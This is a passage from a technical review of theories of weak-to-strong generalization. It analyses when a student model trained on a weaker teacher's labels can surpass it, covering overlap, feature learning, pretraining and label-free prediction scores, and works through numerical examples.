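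These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate its mechanism. By construction, the teacher is confident on all overlap inputs but not on all of the others. Raising the share of overlap inputs therefore probably also makes the weak labels more accurate, which would help the student even if there were no hard pattern to learn.

A synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence. It started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and added overlap inputs five at a time. The teacher could not see the hard features. Most of the student's gain came on hard-only test inputs. On easy-only inputs, the student was at first worse than its teacher because of the wrong labels on hard-only training inputs, but it caught up as the overlap grew.

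If overlap is what matters, a developer with several sources of unlabelled data should collect from the source with the most overlap. Shin and colleagues use a standard bandit algorithm to find it, sampling in each round from the source with the highest estimated overlap density plus a bonus for sources rarely tried. With two sources, whose detected densities were 0.9 and 0.1, this produced better students than random sampling on datasets of product reviews and dialogue comprehension. They do not expect the method to work everywhere, since some datasets contain very little overlap and detection can be noisy.

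### How a network learns the hard signal

The expansion theories assume that the student is robust. *From Linear to Nonlinear* avoids this assumption by specifying the data and the networks and proving what gradient descent does.

Each input has three patches in random order, two containing signals and one containing noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal, the tail might be a hard one, and the grass might be noise. Easy-only inputs have two easy signals, hard-only inputs have two hard ones, and mixed inputs have one of each. The easy signal for a given class always looks the same. The hard signal is a vector h that appears equally often as h and −h, and both forms indicate the same class.

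The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds the results. If it gives h a score of 1, it must give −h a score of −1. So for every hard-only input it classifies correctly, it misclassifies an equally likely input of the same class in which all the signals and noise have their signs reversed. It is therefore wrong on exactly half of hard-only inputs, however many true labels it receives.

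The student has a layer of ReLU filters. Since ReLU sets negative scores to zero, one filter can give a positive output for h and zero for −h, while another does the reverse. The sum of their outputs is the same for h and −h, so the student can learn to put both in the same class.

Mixed inputs provide the labels for this. In the paper's simulation, 40% of inputs were easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% mixed. The teacher's expected error was therefore about 15%, half the share of hard-only inputs, and its measured error was 14.9%. Among 1,000 weakly labelled inputs, the mixed inputs contain 300 hard signals, nearly all with correct labels because the teacher detects the easy signal beside them. The hard-only inputs contain 600 hard signals, about 300 with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones. At the start of training, the effects of these 600 signals roughly cancel out, and the mixed inputs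 move the student towards the right answer.

What happens next depends on the number of weak labels, N. If N is small relative to the noise, the student fits its training labels mainly by memorising the noise patches, and it ends up fitting the wrong labels too. Whether it nevertheless learns the hard signal depends on the ratio

N × (share of mixed inputs)² × (length of h)⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where d is the number of dimensions and σ² is the noise variance in each. Above a certain constant, the student is almost always right on new inputs. Below another constant, its error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs. Because the share of mixed inputs enters as a square, halving it means that the student needs four times as many weak labels.

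In the simulation, the ratio was about 0.5 with 75 weak labels and 13.5 with 2,000. The student trained on 75 labels fitted every weak label and did about as well as its teacher. The student trained on 2,000 also overfitted, but it beat the teacher.

When weak labels are abundant, the student learns both signals before it can memorise much noise. The theorem guarantees that at some point early in training, the student predicts the true label for every training input, including those with wrong weak labels. In the simulation with 20,000 labels, test accuracy came close to 100% while agreement with the weak labels stayed near the teacher's accuracy of 85%. Further training raised this agreement and reduced test accuracy.

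The proposed explanation for the decline is that an example has less influence on training once the student fits it well. Suppose the student gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on every input with a hard signal. With the usual logistic loss, an example then has a weight of 0.1 if its weak label is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. For every 1,000 inputs, the 600 hard-signal inputs with correct labels have a total weight of 60, while the 300 with wrong labels have a total weight of 270, so the student begins to forget the hard signal. This explanation is an informal argument supported by simulations, and the paper does not prove it.

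In this explanation, the student unlearns something it already knew, which would explain why overtraining hurt the reward models of Burns and colleagues. In the explanation based on random feature networks, by contrast, the student's features never change, and late in training it copies errors that are slow to learn.

The simulations fall well outside the theorems' conditions, which require far more dimensions than training examples and many more mixed inputs than hard-only ones. The predicted behaviour appeared anyway, so the conditions may be stricter than necessary.

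A test on images of handwritten digits is less conclusive. Each input combined two digits that were both even or both odd, surrounded by noise, and the task was to say which. Digits from 4 to 9 served as hard signals and were dimmed to 2% of their normal brightness. Compared with its teacher, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall in relative accuracy matches the theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across the five runs, so the later decline could partly be chance.

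### Does the student have to underfit?

Xue and colleagues object that both Lang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues attribute correction solely to underfitting, the student's failure to fit the mislabelled training examples. That explanation leaves out benign overfitting, which is how Wu and Sahai's student models succeed.

The objection holds against Lang and colleagues' explanation that the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making others. Their bounds are more general, because they measure misfit over all possible inputs, of which the training set is normally a tiny part. A student could match every weak label it was trained on, disagree with the teacher on new inputs, and still satisfy the bounds, provided it was robust at most inputs. But the theory gives no reason to expect robustness from a student that has memorised wrong labels.

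Xue and colleagues' own analysis, which is based on kernels, can supply such a reason, because it calculates the student's predictions from its representation and so identifies which errors carry over to new inputs, even when the student overfits. It assumes a linear student whose training and test inputs come from the same distribution. The expansion bounds apply to any classifier and any teacher, including a handful of rules. They also explain how a student can learn to classify inputs of a kind that its teacher never labels, which the kernel analysis does not address.

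*From Linear to Nonlinear* suggests that the structure of the data can matter whether or not the student underfits. The student that memorised the wrong labels and the one that stopped before fitting them both learned the hard signal from mixed inputs. Memorising those labels did the first student little harm because it relied mainly on noise patches, which do not recur in new inputs.

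## What changes when the student's features are trained?

When fine-tuning changes a network's first layer, it can strengthen a feature that was barely present before. Theories with fixed features, including recent ones such as Oliveira and Paquette's, cannot describe this, because in them a feature that is barely present before training stays that way.

According to Awano and Suzuki, Burns and colleagues suspected that full fine-tuning gains its extra accuracy by making concepts from pretraining more "salient". On this view, the student already has the knowledge in latent form, and the weak labels elicit it, making it usable. A theory of elicitation has to specify what the student has before fine-tuning and show how gradient descent on imperfect labels improves it.

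### How a neuron finds a direction

The theories in this section use models built from neurons that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. Training the first layer rotates a neuron's weight vector w. The target depends on the input x only through one or more directions θ, for instance as f(θ·x), where f is the link function. A neuron's alignment m is the cosine of the angle between w and θ, and the neuron has learned the feature when m is close to 1. In d dimensions, a random neuron has an alignment of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,024.

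The shape of the link function f determines how fast the alignment grows. For Gaussian inputs, any link function is a sum of Hermite polynomials (t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on) and a constant. The lowest degree in this sum, apart from the constant, is the information exponent p. Gradient descent increases a small alignment m at a speed proportional to m^(p−1). If f rises steadily, p is 1 and even a random neuron starts to turn towards θ at once. If p is 4 and m is 0.03, this factor is only about 0.00003.

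### Learning an easy skill and keeping a hard one

Moniri and Hassani split the target into an easy part with an exponent of 1 and a hard part with a higher exponent, each with its own direction. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language, whereas logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

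The teacher starts with random first-layer weights and takes one gradient step on true labels. This adds the easy direction to its first layer and almost nothing of the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction already in its first layer, because it has pretrained on other tasks that need it. After one gradient step on weak labels, its first layer contains both directions. (The paper measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction. Read literally, this measure does not separate the cases, because random weights of the assumed size already respond to every direction. What separates them is the change that training makes.)

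The result shows that a student can learn something from weak labels without losing what it knew. It does not establish a gain, because the theorem concerns the first layer, not the test error, and the paper's simulations cover only its ridge-regression results. Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on weak labels could make the student forget the hard direction, which is why a single step matters. The student retains the hard skill, but it cannot learn from the weak labels how to use that skill in the new task, because they contain almost nothing about the hard part.

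### Finding a direction inside a known subspace

Awano and Suzuki give the student less to start with and follow its training over many steps. They study reward modelling, where x represents a prompt together with a reply. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each of K tasks:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

For example, one part might score harmlessness and another factual accuracy. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d, but has not identified the direction itself. The student's neurons are already grouped by task, and those in the target task's group start in almost random directions within that task's subspace.

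The teacher is a small network specialised in the target task. It approximates only that task's part of the reward.

1. The student generates an input, which nearly always lies in the target task's subspace.
2. The teacher gives the input a score.
3. The algorithm limits the score to a narrow range around zero and replaces the resulting number u with u × e^u.
4. The student's neurons turn slightly in the direction that increases the correlation between the student's output and the transformed score.

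The transformation speeds up learning by lowering the information exponent. Since u × e^u equals u + u² plus higher powers, the student also learns from the square of the score. Suppose the link function is t⁴ − 6t² + 3, the Hermite polynomial of degree 4. Its square contains the term 96(t² − 1), so the transformed score has an information exponent of 2, and the alignment grows at a speed proportional to m instead of m³.

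The subspace also helps, because a random neuron within it starts with an alignment of about 1/√s. The table compares rough training times for d = 1,024 and s = 128, ignoring constants. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Starting alignment | Speed of growth | Time to reach an alignment of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√1,024 | m³ | 512 |
| 1/√128 | m³ | 64 |
| 1/√128 | m | 2.4 |

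The number of steps also depends on how small each step must be. In s dimensions, random variation between inputs would normally allow steps of order 1/s. But the few inputs from outside the subspace cause occasional large jumps, so the proof uses steps of order s^(−3/2) to control them. The student therefore needs on the order of s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, with one weak label per step. For s = 128, this is about 1,450 labels. Without the subspace or the transformation, training on true rewards for the target task would take on the order of d³ labels, or about a billion.

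This comparison leaves out the data needed to train the teacher. In Awano and Suzuki's construction, a teacher that also starts within the subspace needs on the order of d²s true labels for this link function, or roughly 130 million. The student learns quickly because it can query a model that has already learned the direction.

### What the student gains over its teacher

The theorem guarantees that a constant fraction of the target task's neurons reach an alignment of at least 1 − ε. Up to logarithmic factors, ε cannot be smaller than the largest of three quantities:

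- the error in the teacher's output,
- the teacher's own misalignment with the target direction,
- the share of inputs that come from outside the subspace.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that the student becomes better than its teacher at the target task. It also applies only if all three quantities are at most of order 1/√s, so the teacher, which is weak in the sense of being narrow, must already be good at its task.

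Awano and Suzuki accordingly define the student's advantage more broadly. The student surpasses the teacher because it learns the target direction and also keeps its features for other tasks, which the teacher never had. Burns and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the teacher's own task.

For the other tasks, the second result bounds how much alignment a neuron can lose with the direction it learned in pretraining. This drop in alignment is at most of the order of ε, plus the squared size of the neuron's component in the target subspace, plus a small term for random variation. The bound requires the other task to have many more neurons than the target task, or to carry less weight in the reward.

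These two results suggest a trade-off in first training the student on the text of the dialogues, which helped Burns and colleagues with reward modelling. Awano and Suzuki interpret this step as moving more of the student's generated inputs into the target subspace, which lowers ε. But it may also turn the neurons for other tasks towards that subspace, so the student could forget more of what it knew.

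### The contrast with ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning of the same student, by contrast, can destroy the features of related tasks. Here the student receives true rewards for the target task, untransformed but with some noise, for inputs from all d dimensions. Awano and Suzuki prove that neurons of a sufficiently similar task then turn to the target direction before the target task's own neurons do.

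A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the directions of two equally weighted tasks have a cosine of 0.3, and the other task has eight times as many neurons as the target task. Each of the other task's neurons is pulled towards the target direction one-eighth as strongly as the target task's neurons, but starts with an alignment of 0.3 rather than 0.09. When growth is proportional to the cube of the alignment, m³, the higher starting alignment outweighs the weaker pull. The other task's neurons reach the target direction after about 40 units of time, while the target task's own neurons take about 64. With the transformed scores, the target task's neurons need only 2.4 units, and in that time the alignment of the other task's neurons rises from 0.3 to only 0.41.

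The comparison changes the inputs and the transformation as well as the source of the labels, so it does not show that weak labels are better than true ones. The theorem also covers a teacher with no errors, which would give the student a lower error floor. The teacher's advantage is that it can score any input the student generates. Awano and Suzuki expect that ordinary fine-tuning with explicit regularisation could probably avoid the forgetting.

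### The assumptions behind the result

Besides an accurate teacher and Gaussian inputs, the proof depends on several conditions that may not hold in a language model.

- **The link function is even.** It gives x and −x the same reward, so the reward cannot simply rise along the target direction. If the function had an odd part, the transformation could lower the exponent to 1. Every neuron would then feel a constant pull towards the target direction, including the neurons of other tasks, and the student would forget those tasks.
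- **Inputs are concentrated in the target subspace.** The share from outside must be small compared with 1/√s. The student must therefore know which inputs are relevant before it has learned the task.
- **Tasks have separate groups of neurons.** The theory assumes this division and doesn't derive it from pretraining.
- **Enough neurons have suitable signs.** A constant fraction of the target task's neurons must have activations and output weights that make them turn towards the target direction and not away from it. Awano and Suzuki describe a random initialisation that achieves this.

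Their simulations used two tasks in 1,024 dimensions, with 128-dimensional subspaces and the degree-4 link function. The target task had 64 neurons, the other task had 512, and the cosine between the tasks' directions was 0.3. About 90% of the inputs came from the target subspace. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target neurons with suitable signs and a good enough start had reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons still had an alignment of nearly 1 with their own task's direction. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, while the other task's neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

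These results support the account of the first layer, but they do not show a student outperforming its teacher on the target task. The experimenters made the teacher by adding noise to the true solution rather than by training. If the noise had the scale they appear to have intended, the teacher's neurons had an alignment of about 0.995, better than the student's 0.95.

Another difficulty is that neither the theorems nor the simulations cover training the output layer, and the obvious way to train it would undo part of the result. If the student fits its output weights to the weak labels, the weights for the other tasks shrink to zero, because the labels contain no information about those tasks. The features would remain in the first layer but would not affect the reward. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes from the pretrained output weights, much as developers often penalise a language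 model for moving too far from its starting point.

### How close must pretraining bring the student?

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which pretraining helps only by giving the student a better starting point. The teacher, the student and the ceiling each compute f(w·x) with the same f, and differ only in the direction w. The true direction is v*. Pretraining is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. The student starts from that direction and then trains on weak labels.

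The information exponent p is at least 3, so a student starting from random features would make almost no progress in the steps it takes, even with true labels. If p is 3, the pull on a random neuron is of order 1/d. The student takes a number of steps proportional to d, each with a step size of order 1/d, so its alignment changes by only about 1/d, which is negligible compared with its initial alignment of 1/√d. This argument depends on the task being hard, because with an exponent of 1 the same number of steps would produce substantial alignment.

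A student that starts close enough to v* behaves differently. Let D be its distance from v*. In a region around v*, the gradient's pull towards v*, multiplied by D, is at least

μD² − φD.

Here μ measures how strongly the true labels would pull the student towards v*, and φ is the most that the teacher's errors can change the gradient. The student therefore moves towards v* whenever D is greater than φ/μ. Yao and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, the student stays in the region with high probability. Their upper bound on its expected squared distance from v* starts at the value for the edge of the region and falls towards 2φ²/μ² plus a term that depends on the step size.

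Pretraining has to satisfy two of these conditions. The dominant direction in the inputs must be strong enough to be detected in the analysis, and close to v*. The other two limit the teacher's errors and the step size.

The second condition is demanding. For three example activation functions, the proof guarantees a region that extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from the true direction. A student 6.1° away already has an alignment of 0.994, so pretraining has nearly solved the task. Yao and colleagues describe these angles as worst-case figures, and in their simulations the region extended to about 50°.

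### Does the theorem guarantee a gain?

The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth, but the student improves on the teacher only if it is closer to the truth than the teacher is. The theorem cannot guarantee this when the teacher lies inside the region. The teacher's direction reproduces the weak labels exactly, so the gradient there is zero. Substituting that direction into the inequality shows that φ/μ is at least the teacher's distance from v*. The bound of 2φ²/μ² is therefore at least twice the teacher's squared distance.

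Yao and colleagues point out that a weak teacher may lie outside the region, in which case a student inside it would be closer to the truth. But the theorem also limits φ, and a distant teacher may exceed that limit. This happens with f(t) = t³ − 3t, which the paper gives as an example of a difficult concept. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, any teacher outside the region exceeds the limit.

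There is nevertheless a simple reason to expect a temporary gain. Suppose the teacher is 3 units from the truth and pretraining leaves the student 4 units away, with their errors at right angles. If the student moves in a straight line towards the teacher, it passes within 2.4 units of the truth. Pretraining can therefore help even if it leaves the student further from the truth than its teacher, as long as their errors are unrelated. But if the student trains long enough, it ends up at the teacher's position and the gain disappears.

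The paper's simulations show this pattern. Students that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat their teacher over 2,000 steps. Those that started at 0.7 or more soon beat it, then slowly drifted back towards its level. In shorter runs of 30 steps, students beat the teacher only when the dominant direction in the inputs was close enough to the true direction.

### Evidence from pretraining checkpoints

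Yao and colleagues also used language models saved at different stages of pretraining as students, with 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teachers were smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and the tasks were to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies. Students from early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did poorly. Accuracy improved with further pretraining, then levelled off with some fluctuation.

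The experiment is good evidence that these students need pretraining, but it doesn't test whether weak labels change a student's features, because each student was a linear classifier on a frozen model. The student's accuracy also closely followed that of a linear probe trained on true labels, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data, as expected when both classifiers use the same frozen features. Better features should help a student whether its labels are weak or true, so a rise in accuracy alone is little evidence of how the student corrects its teacher's mistakes.

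The paper calls pretraining an "essential prerequisite", but its appendix limits this claim to language models and acknowledges theories in which students gain without it. Examples include the random feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues and the linear models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In those linear models, a student with no representational advantage gains because it has too few weak labels to reproduce its teacher exactly. That paper treats a pretrained starting point as a complementary source of advantage.

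### Do these theories explain elicitation?

All three theories describe training that changes features, but they differ in how much they leave for the weak labels to do.

| Theory | What pretraining supplies | What weak labels add | What the theorem measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moniri and Hassani | The hard direction itself | The easy direction | Alignment of the first layer after one step |
| Awano and Suzuki | A subspace for each task, separate neurons and relevant inputs | The target direction within its subspace | Alignment with the target and retention of other features |
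| Yao and colleagues | A starting direction close to the true one | A pull towards the truth, with an error from the teacher | Distance from the true direction |

Awano and Suzuki come closest to explaining elicitation. Their student starts out only slightly aligned with the target direction, and many steps of training on weak labels turn this alignment into a strong feature. The theory also explains why latent structure makes learning easier, since the student searches s dimensions instead of d. But the information that picks out the right direction within the subspace comes from the teacher, so the student acquires something the teacher had already learned, and pretraining makes it easier to learn.

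Elicitation, in the stronger sense that matters for supervising more capable models, means that weak labels bring out knowledge of the task that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani's student has such knowledge in its first layer from the start, but their theorem does not show that the student uses it. Yao and colleagues' student may also have some, because its starting direction can correct part of the teacher's error, but their theorem requires that direction to be almost right already.

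None of the theories shows that pretraining a language model produces the structure it assumes. Principal component analysis is at least a real method of learning from unlabelled data, but it is still an assumption that the direction it finds is relevant to the task. Awano and Suzuki cite evidence that language models encode concepts in low-dimensional subspaces and concentrate some tasks in particular neurons. This evidence makes their starting point plausible, but does not establish that the neurons are as cleanly separated, or the generated inputs as concentrated, as their proof requires. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* learns a hard feature from a random initialisation, so the paper avoids these assumptions but cannot explain how training on weak labels draws on knowledge from pretraining.

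## Can the outcome be predicted without true labels?

A developer with several possible weak teachers would like to know in advance which will produce the best student. The developer could train a student on each teacher's labels and measure its error, but this measurement requires true labels, and weak-to-strong training matters most where these are scarce. Xue and colleagues propose a score that ranks teachers using only the pretrained models and some unlabelled inputs. Li and Cai prove that it is generally impossible to determine from unlabelled data alone whether a student will beat its teacher. The two results are compatible because the score does not measure how much a student improves on its teacher.

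### From a theorem to a score

The theorem behind the score concerns the prediction gap, or PredGap, which is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling. It uses two operations on a list of labels. P_w keeps the part that the teacher can learn from its principal kernel, meaning the kernel built only from those directions of its representation that a finite sample estimates reliably. P_s does the same for the student. A penalty shrinks each pattern by the usual factor λ/(λ + β). If f is the list of true labels, then in large samples

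PredGap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)f‖².

Here I − P_w leaves whatever the teacher fails to learn, and P_s keeps the part of this that the student can learn.

The formula still contains the true labels, which Xue and colleagues remove by assuming the least favourable ones. The operator norm of P_s(I − P_w) is the largest size it can produce from any pattern of size 1. PredGap is therefore at most the average squared label times the square of this norm. The average squared label is the same for every teacher on a given dataset, so the norm alone can serve as a score. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

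A small example shows how bad the worst case can be. Suppose the target is a pattern c, and a and b are two other patterns, all of size 1 and at right angles to one another. The student's features can express c and b but not a. Two teachers each have a single feature. When ideally trained, teacher A predicts 0.6c + 0.49a and teacher B predicts 0.6c + 0.49b, so both have an error of 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.40. Teacher A's student drops the pattern a and has an error of 0.16, while teacher B's student copies its teacher exactly and has an error of 0.40.

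| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Student's error, no penalty | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Score, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error, penalty halves b | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Score, penalty halves b | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Without a penalty, both teachers get the same score. If the true labels had been b, teacher A would have learned nothing and its student would have missed the whole target. Some other pattern would have been just as bad for teacher B. The unpenalised score is 1 whenever the student has more principal directions than the teacher, as strong students often will, because the student can then learn some pattern that the teacher cannot learn even in part.

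The score becomes useful once the calculation shrinks the patterns that matter little to the student. Suppose b has a small eigenvalue, so that the student's penalty halves b but barely changes c. The scores then rank the two teachers correctly, which accuracy can't do because the teachers are equally accurate. But this depends on setting the penalty sensibly, and on the true labels following a pattern that the student learns easily.

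Xue and colleagues also derive a second score, the norm of P_s(I − P_w)P_s, which covers only labels the student can express. It gives a tighter limit when the strong ceiling is nearly perfect. For teacher A it is 0.40, and its square, 0.16, equals the student's error. If the teacher has no penalty, the second score is the square of the first, so the two rank teachers identically. This helps explain why the scores performed almost equally well in the experiments.

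### How the score is calculated for real models

The theory doesn't specify which directions of a real representation belong to the principal kernel. Xue and colleagues use the following approximation.

1. Run the unlabelled inputs through both pretrained models and record the representations.
2. Discard every direction whose variance is below a fraction α of the largest.
3. Build a kernel from the remaining directions and shrink its patterns with an effective penalty β. This number stands for all the influences that limit fitting, including early stopping.
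4. Calculate the norm of P_s(I − P_w).

All teachers share one α and one β, and the student has its own, so each experiment has four adjustable numbers.

In each of the three experiments, one fixed strong model learned from many teachers in turn. Xue and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the scores with the students' test errors. The correlation is 1 if both rank the teachers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

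| Strong model | Teachers | Tasks | What training changed | How α and β were set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | A linear predictor | 0.1 everywhere |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | A linear classifier | One setting for both datasets |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All the weights | Best of 98 settings for each dataset |

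They report a strong positive correlation on all eight datasets.

The molecular experiment used the same three datasets as Charikar and colleagues. The teachers had two layers, came in three widths (64, 128 and 256), and had between 1 and 50 epochs of pretraining. This experiment matches the theory most closely, because both models were linear regressions on frozen features and the error was squared error. It also had the least room for tuning, since α and β had the same value for both models and all datasets. But the 150 teachers are not independent tests, because they come from only three widths and teachers that differ by one epoch of pretraining are probably very similar.

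In the second experiment, the strong model was NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors and ranked first at the time on a public leaderboard for such models. Its teachers ranged from averaged word vectors to compact transformers. The tasks were yes-or-no moral judgements, so the students trained on cross-entropy loss, and the error was the share of wrong answers. The theory covers neither this loss nor this error measure. When Xue and colleagues varied α and β, some settings lowered the correlation, but it remained clearly positive in most cases.

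The third experiment departs furthest from the theory, which assumes fixed features, because fine-tuning changes the representation. It follows the training procedure of Burns and colleagues, with one epoch of full fine-tuning on weak labels. The teachers included a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and a 774-million-parameter LaMini model. In place of fixed features, Xue and colleagues used the activations of all layers of each model before fine-tuning, normalised layer by layer. Features from the last layer alone gave worse results.

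### Where the score does better than model size

The simplest alternative to the score is to choose the largest teacher, but in the molecular experiment some teachers of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128. Xue and colleagues attribute this to longer pretraining, which the score reflects because it is computed from the representation, whereas width does not.

With Qwen-7B as the student, they compared the score with two measures of size, the number of activations and the number of directions left after the cut-off. Both correlated poorly with the student's error, while the score still correlated strongly. This comparison covers only the smaller teachers (at most 10,000 activations for the science questions and 8,000 for the other two datasets), so it shows that the score separates teachers of similar size, but not that size would be a poor guide across the full range.

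### How strong is the evidence?

Xue and colleagues chose α and β for the Qwen-7B experiment by trying 98 combinations on each dataset and reporting the best correlation. Finding the best correlation requires the students' true errors, so these results depend on true labels. However, even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.6 means that the score ranks a random pair of teachers correctly about 71% of the time. A developer who has no labels and must pick α and β blindly can therefore expect the score to be useful but unreliable.

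The theory gives no reason to expect the score to work for a fully fine-tuned model when activations are used in place of features, so the correlation supports the score as a practical tool more than it supports the theorem. Xue and colleagues call this substitution a simple heuristic and suggest gradient features, on which the neural tangent kernel is based, as a more principled choice.

Each experiment used a single strong model, as the theory requires. With a small penalty and well-behaved representations, the student's error is approximately PredGap plus the ceiling's error. For one student on one dataset, the ceiling's error is the same whichever teacher supplies the labels, so ranking teachers by PredGap also ranks them by the student's error. The ceiling's error can differ between students, so PredGap may not rank them correctly. If a larger student can express everything a smaller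 one can, its unpenalised PredGap is at least as high, and a higher PredGap is worse. A model with no features has a perfect PredGap of 0, because weak labels cannot make it worse than its useless ceiling. PredGap therefore cannot help a developer choose a student, and the experiments don't show how results change as students grow.

The most important comparison that Xue and colleagues leave out is between the score and the teacher's own accuracy. There are good reasons to expect accuracy to predict the outcome well. A representation that covers more patterns lowers the score and usually makes the teacher more accurate too. Yao and colleagues found that better teachers produced more accurate students. In the example Xue and colleagues use to illustrate benign overfitting, the square of the score equals the teacher's error, so the two would rank teachers identically.

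The teacher's accuracy is also easy to obtain in these experiments, because training a teacher already requires true labels and a developer could hold some back for testing. The score still has one practical advantage in that a developer can calculate it before fine-tuning any model. But without the comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the correlation reflects the match between teacher and student, and how much arises because better teachers produce better students.

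### When a less accurate teacher is better

Li and Cai show that a teacher's accuracy can in principle be a very poor predictor of the student's accuracy, because an unpenalised linear student copies only the part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express.

Suppose the student can express the target. One teacher has a total error of 10, with 1 inside the student's features and 9 outside them. A more accurate teacher has an error of 4, all of it inside. The first teacher's student has an error of 1, and the second teacher's student has an error of 4.

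The same problem affects combinations of teachers. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the most accurate mixture of their labels gives a weight of 2/7 to the first teacher and 5/7 to the second. A student trained on this mixture has an error of about 2.1. The best mixture for the student has weights of 4/5 and 1/5, and reduces its error to 0.8. Li and Cai prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large relative to the smallest achievable excess over the ceiling's error.

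Choosing the teacher with the largest gain does not solve the problem. A third teacher with an error of 4 inside the student's features and 20 outside them would give a gain of 20, the largest of the three, but its student would still have an error of 4.

How often this matters in practice is unknown. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments and leave real models to future work.

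### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the gain

Let g be the weak labels and s the student's predictions. For any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, including ridge regression and early stopping with fixed settings,

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

A developer can calculate the first two terms from unlabelled inputs. The last term contains the target, and it measures whether the teacher was right where the student disagrees with it.

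Li and Cai's example uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1. The student's features are u and z. Teacher 1 predicts 2u + z + v and teacher 2 predicts −2u + z − v, so their students predict 2u + z and −2u + z. The target is either ½u + v or its negative.

| | Target ½u + v | Target −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
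| Gain from teacher 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Teacher 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's error | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from teacher 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first entry follows from subtracting the target from teacher 1's prediction, which leaves 1.5u + z, with a squared size of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's prediction minus the target is 1.5u + z − v, and the extra v term raises the squared size by 1, to 4.25.

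The two targets have the same inputs, weak labels and predictions from both students, and the strong ceiling's error is 1 for both. Any rule that uses only unlabelled data must therefore predict the same sign for the gain in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Even a rule that guesses at random has at least a 50% chance of being wrong for one of the two targets.

These teachers are very bad, since always predicting 0 would give an error of only 1.25. But even when the teacher is accurate, the same misfit can accompany a gain or a loss of equal size.

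The choice between teachers depends on a different part of the target. The errors of two students differ by

‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩.

For an unpenalised student, s₁ − s₂ lies in the span of the student's features, whereas g − s lies outside it. In the coin example, the sign of v in the target determines the gain, and the sign of u determines which teacher is better. A developer who knew that the student could express the target could calculate every gain from the misfit but might still not know which teacher to use.

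However, not knowing which teacher is better can add little error. The best mixture for the student puts a weight of 5/8 on the better teacher and gives an error of 2. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 for either target, and no rule without true labels can guarantee a smaller increase than this 0.25.

### What knowledge of the teachers' training adds

A developer usually knows how the teachers were trained. Suppose each teacher is an ideal least-squares fit of the target on its own, known features. Its predictions are then the projection of the target onto those features, so the developer can read that part of the target exactly from the weak labels. Only the part orthogonal to all the teachers' features remains unknown.

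Li and Cai define a teacher's leakage as the part of its student's predictions that lies in this hidden region. The hidden part of the target affects the gain from a teacher only through its inner product with that teacher's leakage. Unlabelled data therefore determines all the gains if and only if every teacher has zero leakage. It still determines which teacher or mixture is best if all teachers have the same leakage, because the hidden part then changes every student's error equally.

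These conditions are strict. Real teachers do not satisfy the premise exactly, because they learn from finite, noisy samples and their predictions only approximate the projection. Unlabelled data are also not enough to confirm the premise.

One can also assume that each teacher's predictions are some multiple of the target plus errors unrelated to the other teachers' students. With three or more teachers, one can then compare their predictions to learn everything needed to choose among them, except for one common scale factor. A few true labels can supply this factor, and the number required does not grow with the number of teachers. The gains are still undetermined. The assumption is also easy to violate, since language models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes.

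### What a few true labels add

In the coin example, a single noiseless true label is enough to tell the two targets apart, because multiplying the label by v always gives a positive number for the first target and a negative one for the second.

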